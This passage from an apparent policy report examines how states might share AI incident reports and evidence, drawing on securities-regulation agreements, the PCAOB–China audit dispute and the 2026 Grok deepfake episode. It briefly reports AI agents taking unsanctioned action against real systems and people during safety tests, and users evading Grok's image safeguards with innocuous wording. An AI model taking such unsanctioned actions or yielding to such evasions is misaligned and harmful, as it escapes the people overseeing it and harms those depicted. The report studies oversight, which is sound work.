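The EMMoU asks signatories to use their "best efforts" to protect confidential information. That is a reasonable standard for bank records, because a leak mostly harms the people named in them. Details of unfixed weaknesses in AI systems need tighter control, but only until the developer has supplied a fix and customers have installed it. Instructions for making a biological weapon may stay dangerous for decades. If an authority learns that a model produced such instructions, it can tell others what kind of weapon they concerned and how the user obtained them, without sharing the text. Specialists who need the text could read it at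 the authority that holds it.

Sharing trade secrets requires more trust between states in AI incident response than in securities enforcement. A securities regulator that receives a foreign bank's records usually has little interest in helping that bank's competitors. But many governments are trying to build up their own AI companies, which could benefit from a developer's account of how it trained a model. A rule limiting use to incident response would forbid passing the account to those companies, though the sender would struggle to detect a breach. States are therefore likely to give their rivals less technical detail than their allies, whatever the terms of any agreement.

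### Which reports may legally go abroad

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential, to protect interests that include trade secrets, public and national security, and the integrity of legal proceedings (European Commission, *Recital 167*, in the Act's preamble). The duty also applies to information that developers of general-purpose models send the AI Office, including incident reports.

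Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* reproduces two paragraphs of the Act that affect sharing. Paragraph 4 preserves authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation", but creates no new ones. Paragraph 5 permits but does not require the exchange of confidential information with regulators outside the EU. Any such exchange must be necessary and comply with international and trade agreements, and the two sides must have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

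An authority in the EU could therefore warn D's hospitals to disconnect a particular version of the agent, because the warning need not contain secrets. The authority would need a confidentiality arrangement with D before sending the developer's analysis of the fault. Paragraph 5 allows multilateral arrangements, so one agreement containing IOSCO's two promises could satisfy that paragraph for every member. Transfers of personal data would still need to meet the GDPR's separate conditions.

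Critics think Article 78 protects companies too much. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the article only appears to balance secrecy against enforcement, and proposes giving regulators confidential but enforceable access to companies' information. The analysis covers oversight within Europe, but the problem would be worse abroad, since a foreign authority can receive only what a European one has obtained.

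California's SB 53 is more restrictive. The law lists the bodies that may receive incident reports. None is foreign, and a court would probably read a list this specific as excluding foreign authorities. Even before sending a report to a listed body, officials must weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so a foreign government couldn't obtain one by filing a request. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary without companies' names, but it would be too late and too general to help D.

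New York's position is less clear. The RAISE Act is not yet in force, so nobody has tested whether the new office could send reports abroad voluntarily.

For now, a Californian report would have to go through the federal government to reach other countries. The state could send it to a federal agency, which could warn other governments if its own rules allowed, but SB 53 does not require either of them to act. The legislature could fix this by expanding the law's list of permitted recipients to include foreign authorities that have promised equivalent confidentiality. Asking the developer for consent would be quicker. The reporting form could include a box that lets the authority forward the report to named countries, and a developer with worried customers in those countries might well agree.

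### Reporting without a penalty

Authorities can share reports only if companies write them. Some people argue that authorities should therefore promise not to punish a company on the basis of its own report, because a lawyer who expects a fine will advise the company to report as little as possible.

Aviation is the usual example of protected reporting. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not impose a penalty for an accidental violation. The system has received more than two million reports, though that does not prove the protection was responsible. Protection from penalties also matters more to a pilot, who could lose a licence and a livelihood, than to a leading AI developer, for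 which California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial. Such a company probably fears publicity and lawsuits more than fines, so confidentiality may do more than immunity from fines to encourage it to report.

Cybersecurity is a closer parallel. In 2022 Congress passed a law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies. It generally bars governments from using information obtained solely through a company's report to penalise that company.

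The main objection is that shielding weakens deterrence. If reporting a failure removed the penalty for causing it, a developer could release a system without proper testing and protect itself with a prompt report. The hospitals in C would see the company that harmed their patients escape punishment because it reported the failure. A shield also does little to persuade a company that expects nobody to find out. A penalty for staying silent is more likely to make that company report.

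As a compromise, an authority could promise not to use the report itself as evidence but remain free to investigate the incident, as British law allowed with the bankers' answers in *Allen*. C's authority could still use the hospitals' records and the logs from B to fine the developer. Protection on the American model would go much further, because C would have to prove that none of its evidence came from the report. If the authority first learned of the incident from the developer, this could amount to an amnesty. The narrower promise, combined with a penalty for failing to report, would keep most of the deterrent.

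Near misses deserve fuller protection, since there is no victim to compensate and companies seldom have a duty to report them. Some organisations already disclose them voluntarily. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and two leading developers published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute alone recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. But voluntary publication leaves each organisation to choose what it reveals. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with AI industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked trusted systems for sharing incidents and threat information second in importance among measures to improve AI security. The ranking is evidence of demand for such systems, but it does not show that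 protecting reports would lead organisations to submit many of them.

Any such promise must also bind the foreign authorities that receive the report. If an AI agreement copied the EMMoU's clause on unsolicited assistance, which leaves recipients free to use a tip for enforcement, A's authority could promise the developer protection and warn D, and D could then use the same report to fine the developer. An AI agreement should let the sender mark a warning for use only in preventing or containing harm. D could disconnect the agent that day, but would need A's written consent to use the warning as evidence in a case against the developer.

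## When the other state cannot or will not help

State C depends on the authorities in A and B to explain the hospital agent's failure, and either might not help. B's authority may have no power over a cloud provider, and A's may want to protect a company that its government values. Securities regulators have faced both problems and have overcome some refusals, though seldom through their agreements alone.

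### The four grounds for refusal

Under IOSCO's EMMoU, an authority may refuse a request for any of four reasons:

- Helping would break a law in its own jurisdiction.
- Its own state has already started criminal proceedings against the same people over the same facts, or has finally punished them on the same charges.
- The request doesn't follow the agreement's rules, for instance because it leaves out the purpose.
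- Refusal is in the public or national interest.

Domestic law gives a regulator only limited grounds for refusing to help. Because signatories make a declaration about secrecy and blocking laws, a regulator shouldn't be able to cite general bank secrecy, but it could still cite a more specific protection, such as the confidentiality of a lawyer's advice.

Under an exception to the rule about criminal proceedings, the requesting authority can still get help if it shows that the sanction it wants is of a different kind and wouldn't duplicate the other state's. Suppose A's prosecutors had charged the developer over the hospital incident. C could argue that it only wanted to take a faulty product out of its hospitals, not to punish the developer a second time.

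The EMMoU does not define public or national interest, and no court or panel reviews a refusal on that ground. The 2002 MMoU uses the phrase "essential national interest". The EMMoU omits "essential", which makes this refusal slightly easier, although it demands more of its members in other ways.

An authority that intends to refuse must first consult the one that asked, then give written notice explaining why it can't help, though a one-sentence letter would probably satisfy the rule. These steps are useful when the obstacle is a mistake or a matter of scope, since the requesting authority could correct a defective request or narrow one that would breach the other state's privacy law. They are much less useful when the refusal rests on national interest, because the explanation may itself be secret.

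### The audit papers of Chinese companies

For more than a decade while its own regulator belonged to the MMoU, China kept American regulators from seeing the working papers of auditors in China and Hong Kong who checked the accounts of companies listed on US stock exchanges. Since 2002, US law has required the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that the SEC supervises, to inspect the auditors of all such companies, wherever the auditors are. Inspectors read the working papers to find out whether the auditor tested the figures.

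The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) signed the MMoU in 2007, but the MMoU doesn't name audit papers among the evidence it covers, and the PCAOB is not a signatory. In 2009 Chinese authorities ordered auditors to keep the papers for overseas listings inside the country, so if US regulators requested them, auditors had to break one country's law or the other's. When the SEC went to court in 2011 to get the audit papers on Longtop, a Chinese software company suspected of fraud, Deloitte's Shanghai firm replied that handing them over could send its staff to prison.

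The SEC pressured the auditors instead. In January 2014 one of its administrative judges ordered a six-month ban on the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks, but the ban never took effect. The firms settled in February 2015 for $500,000 each. By then the CSRC had begun passing papers to the SEC for its investigations, but the PCAOB's routine inspections remained blocked.

China then tightened its law. Article 177 of the revised Securities Law, in force since March 2020, bars foreign regulators from investigating directly in China. It also bars any organisation or person from sending documents about securities business out of China without the consent of the CSRC and other authorities. The CSRC itself can still cooperate with foreign regulators under this article.

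A month later Luckin Coffee, a Chinese café chain listed in New York, disclosed that staff had invented about $300 million of sales. Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law that December. According to the SEC, the Act requires the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from completely inspecting or investigating audit firms. If so, companies that use those firms must make disclosures in their annual reports. After three consecutive years without access, according to CCH, the SEC would have to ban trading in their shares.

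The PCAOB made that determination for mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. It reported that Chinese authorities would allow access only under a cooperative agreement, and that they then took positions that prevented the two sides from finalising or fully carrying out such agreements.

The PCAOB and Chinese authorities signed a new agreement, the Statement of Protocol, on 26 August 2022. It let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese side, see complete audit papers, and interview the auditors' staff. Inspectors could view but not copy some sensitive items, such as personal data. PCAOB staff tested these terms on site in Hong Kong from September to November, according to the National Law Review's *PCAOB’S Vacating 2021 Determination Under HFCAA Lowers the Risk of Delisting* (2022). Chinese authorities arranged every interview the PCAOB requested.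 On 15 December the board withdrew its 2021 finding, which restarted the count of years toward delisting. Later that month, Congress shortened the period from three years to two.

Access led to inspection findings and penalties. The first inspection reports, published in May 2023, described serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits examined. That November the PCAOB fined three firms based in China and four individuals a total of $7.9 million (PCAOB's *All International Updates*). In July 2025 it revoked the registration of a Hong Kong firm over its work for Luckin and two other companies (Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025)).

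American officials still doubt that the access is complete. In February 2026 SEC Chairman Atkins told a Senate committee that the PCAOB's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). The board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China in October, where he watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC in Beijing (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). The American side repeated that it would not lower its inspection standards and that cooperation depended on continued full access (Caixin, *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩*, 2026).

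### Agreement or threat

The PCAOB credits the threat of delisting, saying in 2022 that access was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created" (Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces 'complete access' to audit papers of Chinese firms*). The order of events supports this claim, though the board has an interest in flattering the legislature that gave it the power. The CSRC belonged to the MMoU for 15 years without opening the papers to inspection. It signed the protocol 20 months after the Act became law, when hundreds of Chinese companies faced removal from American exchanges. Earlier, on a smaller scale, the CSRC had started sending papers to the SEC while the auditors were facing a ban.

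The threat could not have worked without an agreement, though. American inspectors could not force their way into Chinese accounting firms, and somebody had to decide who would choose the audits to inspect and what the inspectors could copy. Congress had also made the threat easy to escape, because its demand was specific, a technical body judged whether China had complied, and companies could keep their listings once it had.

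China may have conceded less than it seems. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Neither government has said that their departure was a condition of the agreement, but it put some of the most sensitive audit papers beyond the PCAOB's reach. A state under this kind of pressure can withdraw what it most wants to hide before it agrees to cooperate.

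### Regulators that lack the powers

China had the evidence and chose to withhold it. More often, a regulator is willing to help but its legislature has not given it the power. IOSCO created the EMMoU to address this problem, but few regulators have joined. At the end of 2024, 130 of 157 eligible regulators had signed the MMoU, according to IOSCO. Regulators from only 32 jurisdictions had applied to the EMMoU, which had been open for seven and a half years.

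The EMMoU seems to have had about 30 signatories since May 2025. The list on the SFC's *IOSCO EMMOU* page, updated in December 2025, has 29 names, so it may be missing one regulator. Mondo Visione's report on IOSCO's May 2026 annual meeting mentions a new signatory to the MMoU but none to the EMMoU.

Spain is the only EU member on the SFC's list of signatories to the stronger agreement, and Japan and mainland China are absent. The MMoU had 131 signatories in February 2026 (IOSCO 2026), which makes 8,515 possible pairs of regulators. The stronger agreement's 30 signatories make only 435 pairs, or about one in twenty. The agreement must be available for a larger share of actual requests, because the United States, Britain, Hong Kong and Singapore have all signed it.

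IOSCO has not published the reasons its working group found for the slow take-up of the EMMoU, though it credits the group's efforts with an increase in applications. In 2024 it handled nine applications, and regulators from South Africa, Guernsey and India signed. The difficulty of getting telephone and internet records can't be the whole explanation, since regulators without those powers can join the lower tier. Some regulators may have little to gain from signing. The MMoU will stay in effect as long as any signatory wants to use it, so a regulator that doesn't sign the EMMoU keeps the arrangement it already has. EU regulators also share confidential information under their own agreement.

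An AI agreement could easily repeat this pattern. If its drafters put log preservation in an optional upper tier, C might find ten years later that B had joined only the lower one. Any power essential to an investigation belongs in the basic agreement, even if fewer states join at first.

### Crypto-assets as a test

Crypto-assets are digital tokens, such as Bitcoin, that people trade on platforms serving many countries at once. They are the closest test of how well the securities agreements work for a new global industry, because most regulators had signed the MMoU before they had any rules for crypto. A platform can also base itself wherever the rules are lightest, as an AI company might.

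IOSCO (2025) examined 20 jurisdictions with significant crypto activity, including Britain, France, Japan, Singapore and Brazil but not the United States or mainland China. All 20 had signed the MMoU, 13 had signed the EMMoU, and 19 had regional or two-party arrangements. Yet only seven had sent a request for information about crypto-assets in the previous two years. Across the sample, the average was one or two requests a year. Most requests concerned market abuse, and the reviewers found no sign of regular exchanges for everyday supervision.

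This is partly because the industry is young. Many of the regulators were still writing their rules, and the reviewers saw little evidence that any of them had yet punished crypto fraud or market abuse, so few had cases that needed foreign evidence. Most also said they had met no barriers to cooperation, but a regulator that has never sent a request is unlikely to have met any. Four of the seven that had sent requests reported barriers, compared with four of the 13 that had not. The numbers are small, but they suggest that regulators discover the obstacles when they try to use the system.

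Regulators classify crypto-assets differently, as securities in one country and as commodities or means of payment in another. Some authorities refused requests because they did not oversee crypto firms or the part of the business in question. Three jurisdictions said others interpreted the IOSCO agreements too narrowly to cover new products. South Korea said it would need to change its law before it could exchange any information on these firms.

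The EMMoU has no dual illegality rule, but this helps requesting authorities less than it seems to. Signatories are to define the EMMoU's terms by the requesting authority's law, unless doing so would make the requested authority exceed its legal powers. A regulator with no power over crypto firms can therefore refuse without citing dual illegality, which leaves the requesting authority no better off than if the rule existed.

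The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a parallel review on the same day. FSB (2025) called cross-border cooperation on crypto "fragmented, inconsistent, and insufficient". Part of the cause was again unfinished regulation. Of 28 jurisdictions that it assessed, counting the EU as one, only 11 had completed their rules for crypto-asset activities. The FSB relied on IOSCO's review for how regulators use the MMoU, so the two are not fully independent. It did add several obstacles:

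- Several domestic authorities often share responsibility for crypto, so a foreign regulator may not know whom to ask.
- Banking regulators and central banks that supervise crypto are mostly outside the IOSCO agreements.
- Secrecy and privacy laws can block or delay an answer.
- Some authorities fear that a foreign counterpart would leak what they send, or would not help them in return.

AI authorities would start with more of these problems than crypto regulators did. C might treat the hospital agent as a medical device, while B had rules only for data protection and A only for the largest models. A request could reach three offices in B, each believing that it belonged to another. An agreed list of incidents would help here too, provided it applied regardless of how the requested state classifies the system that caused them. Each state should name one office to receive requests and require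 it to pass them on. The FSB praises a law in the Bahamas that lets the securities regulator cooperate with any relevant foreign regulator, even where several are involved. AI legislation could use the same wording.

IOSCO also suggests a directory of regulators, an agreement specific to crypto, and standing groups of the authorities that supervise the same firm. Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Thailand belong to a regional agreement under which regulators can share information about firms they supervise before anyone suspects an offence. A standing group for each leading AI developer would let officials in C and D get to know their counterparts in A before an incident.

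### What happens to a signatory that stops helping

IOSCO can act when a signatory shows a "demonstrated change" in its willingness or ability to cooperate. Under the EMMoU, the Monitoring Group discusses the case and can recommend any of these steps:

- a full review by other regulators
- a period in which to put things right
- a public notice of non-compliance
- suspension
- a move to the lower tier
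- expulsion

The three chairs who decide on applications also decide on these recommendations. The signatory has the same rights as a rejected applicant to written reasons, a hearing and a review.

These procedures set no timetable. According to IOSCO's annual report, the Board approved a Compliance Handbook for the MMoU in May 2024. The handbook took effect that October, adding time limits and creating a Compliance Triage Group, which sorts cases and makes the initial decisions. A steering committee of the Monitoring Group helps move cases forward.

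IOSCO does not appear to have publicly suspended or expelled any signatory. The annual report explains the handbook but names no case. Perhaps few regulators refuse to help often enough to warrant either penalty. But signatories must keep their requests and consultations confidential, so IOSCO may also be settling disputes that outsiders never hear about.

Expulsion is a weak threat against a determined state. A regulator that refuses a request on grounds of national interest is using an exception the agreement allows, and the others would have to show that its refusals form a pattern. If IOSCO expelled the regulator, it would lose the right to ask for help, which matters only to a regulator that often needs it. The others would lose whatever evidence it was still sending.

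IOSCO took away votes and committee seats in 2014, but this did not help here either because the penalties applied only to regulators that had not signed the MMoU. The resolution behind the penalties also suggested that members "take precautions" when licensing or supervising firms linked to jurisdictions outside the MMoU, according to Global Custodian. That idea could be applied more widely, because firms dislike extra scrutiny abroad and can press their own government to change its position. The delisting law put the same kind of pressure on Chinese companies, with much more at stake.

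### If State A refuses

The most capable AI models come from a few developers in the United States and China. Their internal tests, training records and engineers are in those two countries, which both treat AI as a matter of national security. If the developer of the hospital agent also supplied A's armed forces, A's authority could refuse C's request for test results simply by citing national security, and nobody outside A could judge whether sharing them would be dangerous. Sometimes it would be, because a detailed account of how a safeguard failed is useful to an attacker.

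C's options depend on the reason for the refusal.

| Reason for refusal | How it might arise | What C could do |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic law | B's privacy law forbids sending patients' records abroad | Ask for logs with names removed, or send an engineer to read them in B |
| Criminal proceedings | A's prosecutors have charged the developer | Show that it wants the agent made safe, not a second punishment |
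| Defective request | C named no law that someone may have broken | Correct the request and send it again |
| No power | B's authority has no power over cloud providers | Ask the developer to release the logs, or ask B's police to preserve them |
| National interest | The developer supplies A's armed forces | Ask for less, test the copy its own hospitals use, or stop using the agent |

Neither the United States nor China would be likely to sign an AI agreement without the national interest ground, but drafters could limit what it covers. A state might be free to withhold test results and design records but still have to tell others which version failed, what it did, how to switch it off and where else it is running. Those facts reveal few secrets, and D needs them to protect its patients.

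The agreement could also require a state that withholds evidence to identify what it is withholding and offer a substitute. In the 2022 audit protocol, for example, China agreed to let inspectors read some sensitive material without copying it. A's authority could likewise let C's engineers read the test results in A. A yearly report to all members could also list each refusal on national interest grounds, which would at least let members see if a state refused every request.

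A government that wants more than this needs leverage, and the delisting law offers a model. C, or a group of states, could set up a technical body to determine each year whether a foreign authority was blocking access to evidence about AI incidents. If it was, developers from the foreign state would first have to warn their customers. If the obstruction continued, they would lose the right to sell high-risk systems in C or in the group's member states.

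This would be harder to do with AI than with audits. In the audit dispute, the United States controlled access to the market and China held the papers. In an AI incident, the United States may hold the evidence, and the state asking for it may be a small customer. A single country that buys the agent for nine hospitals can't frighten a large developer, but the EU, or a dozen smaller states acting together, might. A ban would also hurt hospitals that depend on the agent. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so a ban on sales would cost them little and would not remove the copies already in use.

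Pressure of this kind is also slow. The delisting threat took 20 months to produce an agreement. The PCAOB could wait because it wanted access to every future audit, but C has only 30 days before the provider in B deletes its logs. C would do better to make access a condition of sale, requiring the developer to hand over certain evidence before any hospital installs the agent.

The EU's AI Act already does some of this. A developer outside the EU that sells a general-purpose model there must appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep the model's technical documentation for ten years and give it to the AI Office on request. For the most capable models, the documentation includes the results of safety evaluations. If C were an EU member, the AI Office could read those results without asking A's government. The results would describe the model as the developer tested it before the incident,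 so C would still need the logs from B to find out what the agent did in its hospitals.

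## Running parallel investigations and dividing sanctions

Once C's authority has its evidence, it may find that other authorities also have a case. C could punish the developer for the harm to its patients, D for selling hospitals the same faulty version, and A for not reporting the incident. Securities regulators often face this overlap, because one scheme can break the rules of every market it touches. They have ways of dividing the work and penalties but mostly settle the details case by case.

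### How regulators divide the work

Officials usually begin by deciding who will lead. They consider where the misconduct took place, where the victims, suspects and records are, and which authority has the strongest powers. Eurojust is the agency that helps EU prosecutors work together. Its 2003 guidelines for prosecutors include a written version of this test, with a presumption that a case belongs where most of the crime took place or most of the loss occurred. The other authorities usually stay involved, collecting evidence at home and deciding on their own charges, while the lead authority sets the timetable and questions the main suspects.

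Poor timing can ruin a case. If the French regulator interviews a trader on Monday and the British one searches his partner's office on Thursday, the partner has three days to delete messages. Regulators therefore try to act on the same morning and keep their plans secret until then. The EMMoU helps by keeping requests confidential, but it doesn't require an authority to delay its own search until another is ready. The order of compulsory interviews also matters, as *Allen* showed.

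Regulators can share analysis as well as documents. Working out who traded what, and when, can take months, and the result is as useful to a second regulator as to the first. IFLR describes high-level meetings where the Hong Kong and mainland Chinese regulators discuss intelligence and coordinated investigations.

The MMoU covers only evidence, so it has no rule on who leads an investigation or how to divide penalties. Its closest provision lets a regulator refuse a request because of existing criminal proceedings, which protects one state's prosecution but doesn't settle whose should go ahead. Atkins said effective coordination depended on relationships between regulators.

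Legislators can decide in advance which regulator leads a case. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, the European Commission takes over a case from national regulators when it opens formal proceedings, according to PPC Land.

### The Goldman Sachs settlements

The penalties that the American bank Goldman Sachs paid over 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment fund, show how authorities divide a punishment. Goldman earned about $606 million in fees for arranging three bond sales that raised $6.5 billion for the fund. It admitted conspiring to pay more than $1.6 billion in bribes to officials in Malaysia and Abu Dhabi to win the business, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Goldman Sachs Charged in Foreign Bribery Case*.

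The American, British, Singaporean and Hong Kong authorities all announced their penalties on 22 October 2020. The Justice Department set its own total at more than $2.9 billion. The law firm Willkie (2020) listed the other payments:

| Authority | Payment (US$ million) |
|---|---|
| US Securities and Exchange Commission | 400 |
| US Federal Reserve | 154 |
| New York Department of Financial Services | 150 |
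| British financial regulators (two) | 126 |
| Singaporean authorities | 122 |
| Hong Kong Securities and Futures Commission | 350 |
| Malaysian government | 606 |

The Justice Department counted more than $1.6 billion of these payments toward its own total, which left it about $1.3 billion. The seven payments add up to about $1.9 billion, so it did not give full credit for all of them.

The $606 million Malaysian payment equals the fees that Goldman earned from the fund. Central Banking's *Regulators fine Goldman $2.9 billion over 1MDB* reports that the American total included the forfeiture of those fees. Three months earlier, Goldman had agreed to pay Malaysia $2.5 billion and to recover and return another $1.4 billion in assets, according to Euromoney's *Goldman Sachs’ 1MDB settlement*. In return, Malaysia dropped its criminal proceedings against the bank and its executives, as Courthouse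 News reported. The $606 million is probably part of that settlement. If so, Goldman gave up its fees only once, and the money went to Malaysia, from which the scheme had stolen.

The Justice Department thanked authorities in Britain, Singapore, Switzerland, Luxembourg, Malaysia, France and Guernsey for their help. Most of these authorities were prosecutors, police forces or justice ministries, which cannot sign the MMoU. Only two, Britain's FCA and the Monetary Authority of Singapore, were securities regulators. A large case can therefore depend mainly on channels outside IOSCO, and an AI authority would need links to foreign police and prosecutors as well as to foreign AI authorities.

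American prosecutors also used the size of the penalty to punish delay. They cut Goldman's penalty by only 10 per cent for cooperating because it had been slow to hand over recorded phone calls in which its staff discussed bribery. An AI authority could do the same to a developer that held back its agent's logs.

### Punishing one scheme several times

The main complaint about repeated punishment is that nobody controls the total. Each regulator may choose a fair penalty for its own case, and the company may still pay far more than any of them thought the misconduct deserved. Repeated punishment also discourages companies from coming forward. A company that confesses to one regulator hands evidence to the rest, so if each of them ignores the others' penalties when setting its own, the company's lawyers will advise it to say nothing. Regulators may also race to settle before the company runs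 short of money.

The law rarely prevents authorities in different countries from punishing the same misconduct. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a second criminal trial for the same offence within the Union, but it does not bind states outside. In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), the US Supreme Court confirmed that two separate governments may each prosecute the same act. Even so, Justice Department policy since 2018 has been that prosecutors should consider what a company is paying other authorities, including foreign ones, for the same misconduct. They can still decline to give credit for those payments, for example if the company was slow to disclose the misconduct.

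The usual defence of several states penalising the same conduct is that each is protecting its own public. Michael Coscia, an American futures trader, used a program to move prices in his favour by placing large orders he meant to cancel. On 22 July 2013, the CFTC and the FCA announced their penalties together. The CFTC ordered him and his company to pay $2.8 million for trading on American exchanges, and the FCA fined him about $900,000 for trading on a London exchange. Because each penalty covered only trading in the regulator's own market, neither regulator needed to credit the other's fine. An American jury later convicted him of crimes over the scheme, and in 2016 a judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

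The defence also applies to much of the Goldman case. American prosecutors charged bribery, while the regulators in London and Hong Kong punished weak controls at the bank's local businesses, according to City AM's *Goldman Sachs to pay $3bn to settle charges*. A state that got nothing because another had settled first would have less reason to help in the next investigation.

Overlapping orders to surrender profits are much harder to defend than overlapping fines. If five authorities each order a company to surrender the same $606 million in fees, four of those orders are extra fines. Authorities should give full credit for profits a company has already surrendered, but reduce a fine only to the extent that another authority's fine punishes the same harm.

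### Grok, January to December 2026

Authorities responded to Grok, a chatbot on the social media platform X, without a common plan. On 23 and 24 December 2025, X and Grok's developer, xAI, which belong to the same corporate group, added a button that let X's users edit one another's pictures. Within days, people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. The companies told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they began investigating on 28 December, according to its *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026).

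The Canadian report sets out several estimates of the number of images:

- AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, examined more than 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. Over half showed people in minimal clothing, and 2 per cent showed somebody who appeared to be 18 or younger.
- News reports put the output at more than 6,000 sexualised images an hour, and at 1.8 million between 29 December and 8 January.
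- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated about 3 million for the same 11 days, including more than 23,000 of children.

The hourly figure comes from an analysis of a single day, 5 to 6 January, which found about 6,700 an hour. At that rate, the total over 11 days would be roughly 1.8 million, so the higher estimate implies either a faster average or a broader definition of a sexualised image. The Canadian regulator declined to endorse any total. X said it had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users, while xAI said it had no reliable way to count harmful images made in its separate Grok app.

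Governments responded quickly, but separately:

| Date in 2026 | Place | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | France | Ministers report Grok's images to prosecutors |
| 9 January | Japan | The government summons X's local company and asks for improvements |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, Malaysia | Both block Grok |
| 12 January | Britain | Ofcom, the communications regulator, opens an investigation into X |
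| 14 January | California | The Attorney General opens an investigation into xAI |
| 15 January | Canada | The privacy regulator opens cases against X and xAI |
| 16 January | Philippines | The government blocks Grok |
| 21 January | Philippines | The government lifts its block after xAI promises changes |
| 23 January | Malaysia | The regulator lifts its block after X adds safeguards |
| 26 January | EU | The Commission opens a formal investigation into X |
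| 1 February | Indonesia | The government lifts its block |
| 3 February | France | Investigators search X's Paris offices |
| 3 February | Britain | The data protection regulator opens investigations into X and xAI |
| February | Ireland | The data protection regulator opens an investigation |
| 11 June | Canada | The privacy regulator finds that both companies broke the law |
| 14 October | Britain | Ofcom narrows its investigation |

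Just Security adds that India demanded compliance reports, and that Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images.

None of these cases appears to have led to a fine over the images by early December 2026. The EU's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 was for misleading design, poor transparency about advertising and restricting researchers' access to data, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. Vergnolle (2026) noted in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that the Commission's Grok investigation still had no outcome on 3 December. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect that week.

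Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that Ofcom could fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue but had not issued even provisional findings. Canada's regulator rejected the companies' argument that users were mainly responsible for the images. It left the case unresolved because the companies had not shown that their new safeguards worked. The regulator cannot issue fines, and its head, Philippe Dufresne, has asked for that power.

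French prosecutors were investigating alleged complicity in spreading sexual images of children, among other charges, according to PBS. Elon Musk, who controls both companies, and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, did not attend voluntary interviews in April. The authorities said the absences would not hinder the case, according to Euronews (2026). The prosecutors also told the American authorities they suspected the controversy was meant to raise the value of Musk's companies. Musk welcomed a report that US justice officials had refused to help the French, according to Fortune (2026).

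### What coordination would have changed

Separate pressure had some effect, so Just Security goes slightly too far in arguing that nobody could have stopped the images without effective coordination between states. On 9 January, X limited Grok's public image replies to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that Grok would no longer put real people into revealing clothing. In the samples of 13 and 14 January, close to 10 per cent of images showed people in minimal clothing, compared with over half around the new year. Nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the blocks, the investigations or bad publicity.

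The pressure left two gaps that coordination could have narrowed. According to Just Security, xAI blocked the images only in places where they were illegal, so users elsewhere could keep making pictures of anyone, including people in countries with a ban. Each authority also had to judge xAI's promises on its own. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines all restored access within about three weeks. In June, a report found explicit fakes still on the platform (covered in *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, International Business Times UK, 2026).

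The most useful step would have been for the three governments to agree on a common condition for lifting the blocks. Grok would have had to refuse to undress a real person, whatever country the user was in, and pass a shared test first. Three large Asian markets, with over 400 million people, have more leverage together than any one of them, though even this might not have moved a company whose main market is the United States. The test would have needed to cover evasion, since users were getting past the safeguards with innocent words such as "floss". It would also have had to start within days. Ofcom planned an audit using accounts and devices it controlled, but announced it on 17 February, after the last of the three blocks had ended, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

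Naming a lead authority would probably have changed little. The EU had one, which prepared its case with the Irish regulator, and it still had no decision after ten months. A lead authority may also lack power over the developer. Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, so it could investigate only X. According to the law firm Katten, British law exempts chatbots that talk only to their own user, do not search several websites and cannot produce pornography. A lead regulator with such limits would need partners that could investigate the developer.

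Crediting one regulator's penalties against another's would not have helped either, because there were no fines to credit. Simultaneous searches might have protected internal documents, but the images were already public and the companies already knew that regulators were interested. An agreement on which regulator would lead would not have forced American officials to help France.

Authorities most lacked the domestic power to act quickly. Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, but it must first show that a breach is continuing. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, says in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, that the court process does not allow "particularly speedy action", and suggests a new power to order urgent interim measures. Without such a power, Britain could not have joined a coordinated suspension in January, even if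 it had wanted to.

The EU could also have intervened earlier. The DSA requires X to report each year on the risks of its service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". She asks whether Europe should enforce its existing rules before adding more. Here, the case for enforcing existing rules is stronger than the case for more coordination, because the Commission could have challenged those reports before the scandal without help from abroad.

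### Who would act in the four-state case

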